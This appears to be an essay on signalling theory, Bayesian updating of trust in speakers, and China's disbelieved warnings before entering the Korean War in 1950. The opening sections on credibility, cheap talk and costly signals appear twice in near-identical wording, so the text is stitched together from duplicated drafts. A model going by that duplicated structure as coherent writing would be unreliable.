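# Why costly warnings are disbelieved when they do not fit what the audience expects of the speaker

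## What makes a warning credible

A warning is credible when its audience has good reason to believe it. Economists, political scientists and biologists study credibility as part of signalling theory, which examines how someone can convince others of what they don't know when everyone is aware that the speaker might gain by lying. Its best-known result is that a message deserves more weight if a liar would have had too much to lose by sending it. Audiences do not always give such messages that weight. Early in October 1950, Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would fight if American troops crossed into North Korea. Chinese divisions had already massed near the border. Officials in Washington mostly dismissed the warning as a bluff, and about a month later American troops were fighting Chinese soldiers.

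A warning, in the broad sense, is any statement that harm is coming. A threat is a warning in which the speaker would inflict the harm, usually unless the audience does what the speaker wants. A bluff is a threat the speaker does not intend to carry out, or a warning the speaker does not believe. The audience for a threat mostly has to judge whether the speaker means it, but for other warnings it also has to judge whether the speaker knows enough about the danger to be right, because a sincere speaker can be wrong.

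### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that costs the speaker nothing to send, whether it is true or false. It can still be informative, as *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows with an example. A firm has a demanding job that suits an able worker and an undemanding job that suits a less able one. Sally, the applicant, knows her own ability, but the firm thinks she is equally likely to be either kind of worker. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so the firm can ask her. But if the demanding job pays enough that she wants it whatever her ability, she will say she is able either way. The firm then learns nothing from her answer and still considers the odds even.

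Most real speakers fall between these cases. Suppose Sally wants the firm to think she is slightly more able than she is. The firm cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from her claim, because she would anticipate this and add it back. Farrell and Rabin drew on a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which rough statements can be credible when precise ones are not. If the firm takes only a few broad categories seriously, claiming the next category up may exaggerate Sally's ability more than she wants. The more she wants to exaggerate, the broader the categories must be. An audience can therefore still learn something from cheap talk by a speaker with some interest in causing alarm, perhaps whether a danger is serious or minor, but it is unlikely to learn the danger's probability.

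There is also always an equilibrium in which the audience ignores cheap talk altogether. Speakers who expect to be ignored have no reason to choose their words carefully, which gives the audience good reason to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin thought this absurd as a description of people who share a language and an interest. They argued that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Much of the trouble with warnings comes from how audiences answer that question.

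### Costs that separate the sincere from the rest

When interests conflict, an honest speaker needs a signal that a dishonest one will not copy. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could learn anything about an applicant from education. His answer requires the signal's cost to differ between the two kinds of sender, a condition that is easily lost when people repeat the result. Suppose being believed is worth 2 to any speaker, and a signal costs a sincere speaker 1 and a bluffer 3. The sincere speaker gains 1 by sending it, while the bluffer would lose 1 and so stays silent. If the signal cost both of them 1, both would send it, and the audience would learn nothing despite the cost. If it cost both of them 3, neither would send it.

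A costly signal is a statement or act that is easier for a sincere sender than for an insincere one, so sending it is evidence of sincerity. An act that is equally hard for both doesn't qualify, however hard it is. Spence pointed out that a signal can sort people on one quality but not on another. For example, resigning from a good post to raise an alarm is easier for someone who believes in the danger, but also for someone who is rich or was going to leave anyway.

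In Spence's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones a half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least k units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay out of school if 1 > 2 − k, and the more productive enrol if 2 − k/2 > 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. Since the costs alone do not determine which threshold in that range applies, what counts as sufficient proof depends on the employer's expectations. If the employer required 2.5 units, even the more productive workers would not enrol.

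Spence thought that employers correct such expectations over time, because they hire repeatedly and see how people with each level of schooling turn out. He limited this claim to signals that employers observe. If nobody sends a signal, employers get no evidence to test their beliefs about it. This seems to me where the theory helps least with unexpected warnings. A government that hears a kind of warning once in a generation has no record of how such warnings turned out, so it has to guess how much a bluffer would have lost by sending one.

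## What makes a warning credible

A warning is credible when its audience has good reason to think it true. Signalling theory, which is used in economics, political science and biology, covers how a speaker can convince a listener of something only the speaker knows, when both are aware that the speaker might gain by lying. Its best-known result is that a message deserves more weight if a liar would have lost too much by sending it. Audiences do not always give such messages that weight. Early in October 1950, Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would fight if American troops crossed into North Korea. Chinese divisions had already massed near the border. Officials in Washington largely took the message for a bluff, and about a month later American troops were fighting Chinese soldiers.

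Broadly, a warning is any statement that harm is coming. A threat is a warning of harm that the speaker would inflict, usually unless the audience does something the speaker wants. A bluff is a threat that the speaker does not intend to carry out, or a warning that the speaker does not believe. The audience for a threat mostly has to judge whether the speaker means it, but for other warnings it also has to judge whether the speaker is right, since a sincere speaker can be mistaken about a danger.

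### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that costs the speaker nothing to send, whether it is true or false. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses an example to show that such a message can still be informative. A firm has two jobs to fill, a demanding one that suits an able worker and an undemanding one that suits a less able worker. Sally, the applicant, knows her own ability, but the firm thinks she is equally likely to be either type. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can ask her which type she is. But if the demanding job pays enough that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will say she is able either way. The firm then learns nothing from her answer and falls back on what it believed before she spoke.

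Most speakers fall between these cases. Suppose Sally wants the firm to think she is slightly abler than she is. The firm cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from her claim, because she would expect this and add the amount back. Farrell and Rabin drew on a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which rough statements can be credible even when precise ones are not. If the firm takes only a few broad categories seriously, claiming the next category up may exaggerate Sally's ability more than she wants. The stronger her wish to exaggerate, the broader the categories must be. So an audience can still learn something from cheap talk by a speaker with some interest in raising alarm, perhaps whether a danger is "serious" or "minor", though hardly its probability.

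In game theory, ignoring cheap talk altogether is also always an equilibrium. Speakers who expect to be ignored have no reason to choose their words carefully, which gives the audience good reason to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin thought this was an absurd description of people who share a language and an interest. In their account, people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Much of the trouble with warnings comes from how audiences answer that question.

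### Costs that separate the sincere from the rest

When interests conflict, an honest speaker needs a signal that a dishonest one will not copy. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how education could tell an employer anything about an applicant, and his answer requires the cost of the signal to differ between the two kinds of sender. Suppose being believed is worth 2 to any speaker, and a signal costs a sincere speaker 1 and a bluffer 3. The sincere speaker gains 1 by sending it, while the bluffer would lose 1 and so stays silent. If the signal cost both of them 1, both would send it, and the audience would learn nothing even though both had borne the cost. If it cost both of them 3, neither would send it.

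A costly signal is a statement or act that is easier for a sincere sender than for an insincere one, which makes it evidence of sincerity. An act that is equally hard for both does not qualify, however hard it is. Spence pointed out that a signal can sort people on one quality but not another. Resigning from a good post to raise an alarm is easier for someone who believes in the danger, but it is also easier for someone who is rich or was going to leave anyway.

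In Spence's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers a half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least k units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive stay out of school if 1 > 2 − k, and the more productive enrol if 2 − k/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for every k between 1 and 2, so the employer's expectations, and not the costs alone, determine how much schooling counts as sufficient proof. If the employer insisted on 2.5 units, even the more productive workers would get no schooling.

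Spence thought that employers correct such expectations over time, because they hire repeatedly and see how people with each level of schooling turn out. He limited this claim to signals that employers actually observe. If nobody sends a signal, beliefs about it are never tested, and an audience facing an unexpected warning is in roughly this position. A government that hears a particular kind of warning once in a generation has no record of how such warnings turned out, so it has to guess how much a bluffer would have lost by sending one.

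Biologists have also long disagreed about whether a signal must be costly to be honest. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's plumage is an honest advertisement because it is a burden, an idea he called the handicap principle. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) argues that this is a mistake. According to the paper, later theoretical work shows that the cost an honest signaller bears is neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty, and that differences in benefits can keep signals honest as well as differences in costs can. If a signal costs everyone 1, and being believed is worth 2 to the sincere but only 0.5 to bluffers, bluffers have no reason to send it. By the same reasoning, a person's warning may deserve belief even if it cost them almost nothing, provided a false warning would have ruined them.

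### Paying in advance and paying for backing down

A state in a crisis can make a signal costly in two main ways, which Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called sinking costs and tying hands. A leader who mobilises troops sinks a cost, because the money is gone whatever happens next. A leader who publicly vows to fight ties their own hands, because the vow costs nothing unless they back down, in which case voters or rivals at home punish them.

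A pure sunk cost can only reveal resolve that the speaker already had, because it doesn't change the choice between fighting and giving way, whereas tying hands can create resolve. Suppose a leader would lose 4 by fighting and 1 by giving way, and so would give way. If a public vow adds 5 to the loss from giving way, the same leader now fights. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that leaders in some real cases do seem to bluff, and that the model does not explain why its logic fails there.

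Costly warnings may be disbelieved because real signals have more than one effect. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) observed that mobilising an army costs money and also improves the odds of winning, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once. When he put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible in equilibrium, so an audience may have reason to suspect a bluff even when troops are massed. Honest warnings can also be doubted. In lecture notes on crisis bargaining, Slantchev (2014) remarked that tough opponents may be unable to distinguish themselves from weak ones.

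In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two types to sunk costs and tied hands by asking when the speaker incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the speaker later does. Installment costs come in the future whatever the speaker does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs come now, but the speaker can recover some of them by following through. The scheme is about threats and promises, and it fits other warnings only loosely. Still, an official who resigns in order to warn has clearly sunk a cost, while a forecaster who names a date is closer to having tied hands, since the cost comes only if the date passes without the predicted event.

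### How far a warning should move belief

Even a signal that no bluffer would send leaves open whether the harm is coming. For that the audience also needs its prior, which is how probable it thought the danger before anyone spoke, and the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule in its odds form multiplies them:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

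For example, an audience might put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. If the chance of hearing this warning from this speaker is 60 per cent when an attack is coming and 10 per cent when none is, the likelihood ratio is 6. The warning then raises the odds to 6 to 19, a probability of 6/25, or 24 per cent. This is almost five times the original estimate, but the audience still thinks, correctly on these numbers, that the attack will probably not happen.

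A costly signal can lower the 10 per cent chance of hearing a warning when the danger is not real. Suppose that half of those false warnings come from bluffers and half from honest people who have misread the evidence. If the warning is too costly for any bluffer to give, only the honest mistakes remain, at 5 per cent. The likelihood ratio doubles to 12, and the probability that the warning is true rises to 12/31, about 39 per cent. Raising the cost further does not filter out the honest mistakes, because sincere people who are wrong will accept it as readily as sincere people who are right.

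Discounting means giving a warning less weight than it would get from a fully trusted speaker. An audience is discounting if it multiplies the odds of an attack by 6 when it would multiply them by 12 for a speaker it did not suspect of bluffing. This discount is correct if bluffers send half of the false warnings. The decision to act also depends on the damage an attack would do and the cost of preventing it. If the attack would do damage of 100 and a precaution that prevents it costs 10, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 10 per cent. An audience that puts the probability at 24 per cent should therefore take the precaution, even though it thinks an attack is unlikely. Some audiences that look foolish in hindsight for disbelieving a warning may have estimated the probability sensibly and then made a poor decision.

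### Which expectation the warning breaks

People who say that a warning "doesn't add up" can mean quite different things, and the arithmetic treats them differently.

A warning may not fit what the audience expects because it goes against the speaker's interests. A shipowner who tells passengers that his own ship is unsafe loses their fares if they believe him, so he has no obvious selfish reason to invent the warning. Bluffs should then be a very small share of the false warnings, and on the numbers above, belief should rise from 24 per cent towards 39. This kind of surprise should therefore often help the speaker. It stops helping when the audience finds, or thinks it has found, another motive, for example that he owns a second ship with more expensive tickets. An audience already convinced that he is a salesman will look for such a motive.

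A warning may also not fit what the speaker does, as when the shipowner calls the ship unsafe and then boards it with his children. This gap between what a speaker warns of and how the speaker acts is a conduct mismatch. Suppose three in ten owners who had given a true warning would board anyway, against nine in ten who had given a false one. Taking the boarding into account then lowers the likelihood ratio from 6 to 2, and the probability that the warning is true to 2/21, a little under 10 per cent. That is still above the 5 per cent the passengers started with. The result depends heavily on the three in ten. Sincere people do carry on despite dangers they believe in, out of habit or because they have no alternative, and the more of them there are, the weaker the mismatch is as evidence against the warning. A break with habit can also make a warning more credible, as when a captain who has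 sailed in all weathers for thirty years refuses to leave port.

The last possibility is that the warning does not fit what the audience thinks can happen. If the passengers put the chance of sinking at one in a thousand, the same likelihood ratio of 6 raises it only to about 0.6 per cent. Even if they were sure the owner was not bluffing, it would rise only to about 1.2 per cent. They can therefore disbelieve the warning without distrusting the owner, though such an improbable message may also lead them to trust him less. Whether their disbelief is reasonable depends on whether one in a thousand was a sensible estimate, and people seldom have the records to judge that for rare disasters.

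### The warnings that nobody remembers

Collections of ignored warnings make audiences look like worse judges than they were. If audiences dismiss a hundred warnings and five come true, historians write about the five. Their readers see only dismissals that ended in disaster, although dismissal was correct in the other ninety-five cases. Successful warnings also distort the record, because an audience that takes precautions and prevents the harm may later decide that there was never any danger.

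Nikita Khrushchev's ultimatums over Berlin were warnings that did not come true. In November 1958 the Soviet leader gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree to withdraw their troops from West Berlin, or he would hand East Germany control of the access routes. He had made the threat in public and with a deadline, which by Fearon's logic should have made it damaging to abandon. The deadline passed in May 1959 and he did not carry out the threat. He renewed the demand in June 1961 with a year-end deadline, which he dropped in October. The Berlin Wall went up in between, but Western troops stayed and the Western powers kept their access. Their governments had refused to yield but did not dismiss the danger, and President Kennedy asked Congress for more troops and money in July 1961. Had Khrushchev carried out his threat, their refusal might now be remembered, like Washington's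 reading of Zhou Enlai, as a famous failure to heed a warning.

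## How an unexpected warning can reduce trust in the speaker

In practice, a surprising claim also changes the audience's opinion of the speaker, which this report has so far treated as fixed. If a neighbour runs in to report a tiger in the street, listeners will think a tiger somewhat more likely than before and the neighbour somewhat less reliable. Both reactions can be correct, and the same calculation produces both.

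### Judging the claim and the speaker together

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out the best-known model of this effect in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). The audience does not know whether the danger is real or whether the speaker is reliable, and before the warning it treats these as unrelated questions. A reliable speaker warns if the danger is real and stays silent if it is not. An unreliable speaker is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real. This is a fair description of how the audience sees someone whose statements have no connection with the facts, though hardly anyone chooses their words at random. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* notes that if the audience were certain the speaker was unreliable, the warning would not change its belief in the danger.

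The model needs three numbers. The prior probability of the danger is h, the audience's prior trust in the speaker (the probability that the speaker is reliable) is r, and the chance that an unreliable speaker warns is a. A warning can come from a reliable speaker facing a real danger, which has probability rh, or from an unreliable speaker, which has probability (1 − r)a. The chance of hearing a warning at all is therefore

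P(warning) = rh + (1 − r)a

Reliable speakers account for rh of this total, so trust after the warning is

P(reliable | warning) = rh / [rh + (1 − r)a]

The danger is certain if the speaker is reliable, and keeps its prior probability h if the speaker is not. Hence

P(danger | warning) = [rh + (1 − r)ah] / [rh + (1 − r)a]

Trust falls if the second formula gives less than r. Dividing by r turns that condition into h < rh + (1 − r)a, which simplifies to h < a. Reliable speakers warn only as often as the danger occurs, so if unreliable speakers warn more often than that, a warning makes it more likely that the speaker is unreliable.

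Suppose the audience puts the chance of danger at 5 per cent and the chance that the speaker is reliable at 50 per cent (r = 0.5), and thinks an unreliable speaker is as likely to warn as not (a = 0.5). The chance of a warning is then 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.275. After hearing one, the audience should raise its estimate of the danger from 5 per cent to 0.0375/0.275, or about 14 per cent, and lower its trust in the speaker from 50 per cent to 0.025/0.275, or about 9 per cent.

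The same results are easier to see in odds. The warning multiplies the odds of danger by 1 + r/[(1 − r)a], which is 3 here, and the odds that the speaker is reliable by h/a, which is one tenth. The first multiplier does not depend on the prior probability of danger, so a far-fetched warning moves the odds of danger by the same factor as a plausible one from the same speaker, if a is the same for both. People count a claim's improbability twice when they decide that the speaker must be a fool because the claim is absurd, and then ignore the claim because it came from a fool.

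People seem to revise their trust in roughly this way. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with simple messages in which participants, without being prompted, changed their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested Bovens and Hartmann's model on reports from independent and partly dependent sources, and their results supported it.

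After the speaker loses trust, the audience also believes her next warning less. If she then warns of an unrelated danger that the audience also puts at 5 per cent, her warning raises that estimate only to about 6 per cent, because trust in her starts at 9 per cent. She loses this trust before anyone finds out whether her first warning was true, so the effect is separate from what audiences learn from false alarms. Another speaker can restore part of the trust by giving the same warning as her first. If that speaker is independent of her and has the same starting numbers, belief in the first danger rises to 32 per cent and trust in each of them to 21 per cent.

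### What a cost changes

A costly signal works in this model by lowering a. With the danger at 5 per cent and trust at 50 per cent beforehand, the results are:

| Chance that an unreliable speaker warns (a) | Belief in the danger afterwards | Trust in the speaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 9% |
| 25% | 21% | 17% |
| 5% | 53% | 50% |
| 1% | 84% | 83% |

If unreliable speakers warn 5 per cent of the time, they warn exactly as often as the danger occurs, so a warning does not change trust in the speaker, while belief in the danger rises more than tenfold, to 53 per cent. That figure assumes that reliable speakers never make mistakes. If they raised a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there was no danger, it would be 36 per cent.

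A cost still does not deter sincere alarmists, who see disaster everywhere. If they give half of the unreliable warnings, a cost that silences all other unreliable speakers lowers *a* only from 50 to 25 per cent and raises belief in the danger to 21 per cent.

These gains depend on what the audience knows about the speaker's sacrifice. If the audience does not notice it, it keeps a at 50 per cent, and its belief in the danger reaches only 14 per cent, the same as after a warning that required no sacrifice. Doubt about whether the sacrifice is genuine does nearly as much damage. Suppose one unreliable speaker in five could fake it, for instance by resigning after secretly arranging a better job, and would then warn as readily as if no sacrifice were required. The audience should then set a at 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 per cent. Belief in the danger falls from 53 per cent to 30 and trust from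 50 per cent to 26, even if this speaker has given up everything she claims.

An improbable danger (a low h) reduces trust, but a warning that is unexpected from a particular speaker does not necessarily do so. In the first row, the audience had a 27.5 per cent chance of hearing a warning, so it should not be astonished to hear one. If the audience had put that chance at only 5 per cent, with h and r unchanged, a must also have been 5 per cent, and belief in the danger should rise to 53 per cent. It is therefore inconsistent for an audience to be amazed by a speaker's warning and also dismiss it because such speakers always give warnings.

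### A reason to say what the audience already thinks

If surprising statements reduce trust, speakers who care about their reputations have a reason not to make them. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) use this incentive to explain slanted news in *Media Bias and Reputation* (a working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006). In their model, readers do not know whether a newspaper is of high or low quality, and they infer that it is more likely to be good if its reports agree with what they already believed. Newspapers therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs. This can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers, even though the readers' inference is correct.

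This pressure on a speaker with a warning to give can be strong. With the numbers used above, an all-clear raises trust in her from 50 per cent to 66, because the audience expected no danger and a reliable speaker would usually have agreed. A warning lowers it to 9. Suppose an official privately puts the danger at 60 per cent and cares only about being trusted. If nobody will find out the truth, she does far better to give the all-clear. If everyone is certain to find out, a correct statement leaves trust at 67 per cent and a wrong one leaves it at zero. Her expected trust is then 40 per cent if she warns and 27 if she gives the all-clear, so she warns. Overall, warning is the better choice for her only when the chance that the truth comes out is above about 81 per cent.

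Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted that media slant is less severe when consumers get independent evidence about the facts, and that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce it. Audiences often lack such evidence about a warning, because if they take precautions, they may never learn whether it was accurate.

Audiences who know that speakers fear looking foolish can partly allow for it. They should expect unreliable speakers, as well as reliable ones, to keep quiet about unpopular dangers. A warning given despite likely ridicule is then less likely to come from an unreliable speaker, so it deserves more weight than the same words from someone with no reputation to lose. The risk to the speaker's reputation is a costly signal that ties her hands, provided she would lose more by being wrong than by being unpopular.

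### Warnings that nobody was expected to give

An audience may have thought that no speaker, reliable or not, would give the warning it has just heard. It then cannot use Bayes' rule to update its trust in the speaker, because the rule divides by the probability of the warning, which was zero. The same problem arises in game theory with any signal that nobody sends in equilibrium. The usual definition of equilibrium allows the audience to believe anything after such a signal, as long as it responds sensibly to what it believes. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, observed that such audiences "may entertain a wealth of beliefs" and that signalling games therefore usually have many equilibria.

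Some of these beliefs are perverse yet self-sustaining. In the earlier example, being believed is worth 2 to any speaker, and a sincere speaker loses 1 by sending a particular signal while a bluffer loses 3. Suppose the signal is resigning to warn, and the audience would ignore anyone who resigned because it is convinced that only a bluffer would. A sincere speaker would then lose 1 by resigning and gain nothing, so she stays in her post. Since nobody resigns, the audience never sees anything to contradict its belief, which persists even though bluffers would lose more by resigning than sincere speakers would. *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) describes an audience that deters signals in this way as one that "threatens with beliefs".

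Cho and Kreps proposed a test called the intuitive criterion to rule out such equilibria. If a kind of speaker would do worse by sending the unexpected signal than by keeping to the equilibrium, however favourably the audience responded, the audience must give that kind zero probability, as long as some other kind could gain. If one of the remaining kinds would then be sure to do better by sending the signal, the equilibrium fails the test. In the example, a bluffer who resigned would end up with 2 − 3 = −1 even if the audience believed her, compared with 0 for not resigning. A sincere speaker could gain 1. The audience must therefore conclude that anyone who resigns is sincere, and believe her. This makes resigning worthwhile for a sincere speaker, so the equilibrium in which nobody resigns fails the test. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, describes the test as an implicit speech by the sender,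 who here would be telling the audience to believe her because a bluffer would have had no reason to resign.

The test often doesn't settle how an audience should interpret a warning. It rules nothing out when speaking requires no sacrifice, because the audience can interpret a new message exactly as it interprets the old ones. Kreps and Sobel note that no equilibrium of a cheap-talk game can fail the criterion. The test also doesn't help when the sacrifice looks too large. If the sincere speaker also lost 3 by resigning, neither kind of speaker could gain from it, whatever the audience thought. As Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games*, even the stricter rule D1 then places no restriction on beliefs. The audience has to conclude that it misunderstood what the speaker wanted, and it may well decide that the speaker is mad or has a hidden motive.

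Many cases fall in between. If resigning cost a bluffer 1.5, he would gain 0.5 by resigning and being believed, so the intuitive criterion would no longer rule him out. D1 still would, because a sincere speaker gains from resigning if the chance of being believed is above one half, while a bluffer gains only if it is above three quarters. Any response that would tempt the bluffer would therefore tempt the sincere speaker more. But if the audience followed D1 and believed everyone who resigned, bluffers would start resigning too, and the audience would be wrong to believe them. Kreps and Sobel report a more general version of this objection, which George Mailath and colleagues made in 1993, that these tests measure a speaker's possible gain against the payoffs of an equilibrium that the tests themselves call into question.

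Wolitzky shows that the criterion selects a single equilibrium in Spence's education model when there are two types of worker, but that the argument fails with three. Something similar happens when the audience has to allow for a third kind of speaker, the alarmist, as well as the bluffer and the well-informed speaker. An alarmist believes the warning, so he loses 1 by resigning, just as someone who is both sincere and right does. The criterion rules out the bluffer but leaves the other two. The audience may still decide that anyone who resigns is an alarmist and ignore the warning, so the equilibrium in which nobody resigns survives. D1 does not separate these two either, because they gain and lose the same amounts. This seems to be the usual situation with warnings about danger.

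The criterion also requires more proof than an audience may need. Kreps and Sobel considered a used-car market in which sellers of good cars can offer long warranties to set themselves apart. In the equilibrium that the criterion selects, these sellers must offer equally long warranties whether 1 per cent or half of all cars are bad, and can drop the warranties only if no cars are bad. Kreps and Sobel thought this was perhaps the theory's least appealing feature. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, by contrast, an audience that is 99 per cent sure that a speaker is reliable should raise its belief from 5 per cent to 91 per cent even after a warning that required no sacrifice from the speaker.

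Recent work tries to explain where beliefs about unexpected signals come from. Wolitzky describes models in which people try out unusual signals while they are still learning how others respond, so that audiences have met every signal at some point. These models suit hiring better than warnings of war. He also describes a 2021 model by Tommaso Denti in which the audience must make at least a small effort to observe the signal. The less an audience expects a signal, the less reason it has to check for it. In the resignation example, an audience sure that nobody will resign would make no effort to find out whether a given speaker really had, and a sincere speaker who foresaw this would not resign. The equilibrium that the intuitive criterion removes would therefore survive.

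### When disbelief is a mistake

One could object that this account makes every sceptic rational. A model with three adjustable numbers can fit nearly any degree of doubt after the fact, and when Bayes' rule gives no answer, the sceptic has no formula to violate. The objection holds in some cases, since two sensible people can disagree about how likely a rare disaster was and no calculation will settle it. An observer can also mistake distrust for a failure of reasoning. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) drops the axiom of Bayesian updating that expresses complete trust in the source, keeps the others, and relates special cases of the resulting model to biases that experimenters have found in how people update their beliefs.

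But the three numbers must be estimates the audience could have defended before it heard the warning. Someone who claims that half of all unreliable officials would have given a certain warning ought to be able to name a few who did. And Bovens and Hartmann's model cannot produce some reactions, whatever numbers are used.

A warning cannot make an audience less worried, because it never multiplies the odds of danger by less than 1. At worst, it leaves them unchanged. The audience also cannot lose trust in a speaker both when she warns and when she doesn't, because before she speaks, its trust in her must equal the probability-weighted average of its possible later levels of trust. In the worked example, a 27.5 per cent chance that trust falls to 9 per cent balances a 72.5 per cent chance that it rises to 66 per cent. People who would see a company's warning as salesmanship and its silence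 as a cover-up have already made up their minds, and they learn nothing from either.

A sacrifice that the audience accepts as real, and that deters unreliable speakers, cannot make a warning less believable. If someone grows more suspicious on learning what the speaker gave up, they must think the sacrifice attracts unreliable speakers, as it would if resigning brought fame. That is a claim about the value of a, and they can check it. Belief in the danger also should not depend on how inconvenient it would be to act on it. Inconvenience is a reason to demand more evidence before acting, but it should not affect any of the three numbers. People who let it change what they believe are engaged in motivated reasoning.

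The first of these limits disappears if the audience thinks that the speaker may be worse than random. Eric Olsson's rival model, which *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) sets out, lets reliability run from always right, through random, to always wrong. If t is the speaker's expected reliability, belief in the danger after a warning is

th / [th + (1 − t)(1 − h)]

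With h at 5 per cent and t at 0.3, a warning lowers belief in the danger to about 2 per cent. This drop can be sensible if the speaker is an enemy trying to mislead, but it is harder to justify for a salesman, who would give the same warning whether or not it was true.

Olsson's model also shows how an audience can arrive at such a view by a mistake that looks like careful reasoning. Suppose the audience thinks any level of reliability is possible, with an average of two thirds, and hears the same warning three times, each based on a fresh look at the evidence. After each warning it revises both its trust in the speaker and its belief in the danger. It then treats the two as unrelated when the next warning arrives, forgetting that if the danger is real, the speaker has been right every time. Its belief in the danger rises from 5 per cent to 9.5 and then 10.4, but falls to 8.1 after the third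 warning. Expected reliability has dropped to 43 per cent before the third warning, so the audience counts that warning as evidence of safety. If it weighed all the warnings together, its belief would rise to 9.5, 13.6 and then 17.4 per cent.

Few people could avoid this error entirely, because they would have to recalculate from their original opinions after every new statement. It is also unclear how much people gain from revising their trust when they never learn the outcome. Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow tested this in *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018) by simulating audiences that each received ten reports from one source. Audiences that used Olsson's rule to revise their trust after every report ended up about as accurate as those that kept their trust fixed at 66 per cent.

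## China's warnings before it entered the Korean War, 1950

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 and soon pushed South Korean and American troops into a small area around the port of Pusan. On 15 September, United Nations forces under the American general Douglas MacArthur landed at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines. Within two weeks they were nearing the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas, and President Truman's government had to choose between stopping there and going on to unify the country by force. China, whose communist government was barely a year old, bordered North Korea along the Yalu River. The United States did not recognise that government and had no embassy in Beijing, so it learned of Chinese intentions from speeches, agents, its consulate in Hong Kong and other countries' diplomats.

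| Date (1950) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 September | Truman authorises MacArthur to cross the parallel. Washington hears that China's chief of staff, Nie Rongzhen, has promised to resist American provocations. |
| 1 October | Newspapers report a speech by Zhou Enlai on Korea. South Korean troops cross the parallel. |
| 3 October | Zhou summons the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, during the night. |
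| 7 October | American troops begin to cross the parallel. |
| 10 October | Washington learns of a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement that the Chinese people cannot stand idly by. |
| 13 October | Mao Zedong and the Politburo confirm that China will send troops. |
| 15 October | Truman meets MacArthur on Wake Island in the Pacific. |
| 19 October | Chinese divisions start crossing the Yalu in secret. |
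| 25 October | The first large clashes begin. The Chinese break off the fighting in early November. |
| 24–25 November | MacArthur launches an offensive to end the war, and a far larger Chinese army attacks the next day. |

Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, traced the American side of these events through intelligence reports and diplomatic cables, many of them printed in volume VII of the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* for 1950. He found that officials grew more worried as the warnings came in, but most still believed that China would help North Korea covertly and stay out of open war.

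### What Zhou said and what Washington heard

Zhou had already said in public that China would not stand idle if "imperialism" invaded its neighbour's territory, according to The China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950). He did not say what would count as an invasion or what China would do in response.

Zhou was only a little more definite with Panikkar. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), the Chinese record of their meeting, records Zhou's statement that if American troops crossed the parallel to widen the war, China could not sit by, and "we will take charge" (*women yao guan*). The Chinese phrase can mean anything from taking an interest in a matter to taking it over. Zhou also wanted the fighting to stop at once, foreign troops to leave and the countries concerned to negotiate at the United Nations. When Panikkar pointed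 out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while his government would need eighteen to act on his telegram, Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

The version that reached American diplomats was much clearer. On 5 October the acting secretary of state, James Webb, sent a circular telegram, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950). According to Webb, Zhou had told Panikkar China would send troops to help defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. In the Chinese record, Zhou neither explicitly promised troops nor explicitly exempted South Koreans, though he spoke throughout of American forces. Chinese state publishers released that record in 1990 and may have edited it. Panikkar's memoir, published in 1955, does include the exemption.

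Whichever version is closer to Zhou's words, Washington had only Panikkar's report of them. The same problem arose when Panikkar reported another talk with Zhou in June 1952. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1952) passed on the State Department's caution that the accounts rested entirely on the ambassador's memory.

### Why officials took it for a bluff

Many officials distrusted Panikkar. Truman wrote in his memoirs that the ambassador had often played the Chinese communists' game, so his report might be no more than their propaganda. The threat also looked like blackmail to Truman because the United Nations was about to vote on a resolution that would support unifying Korea. In a paper of 2 October, the CIA had already dismissed earlier Indian warnings because it considered India biased against American policy in Korea.

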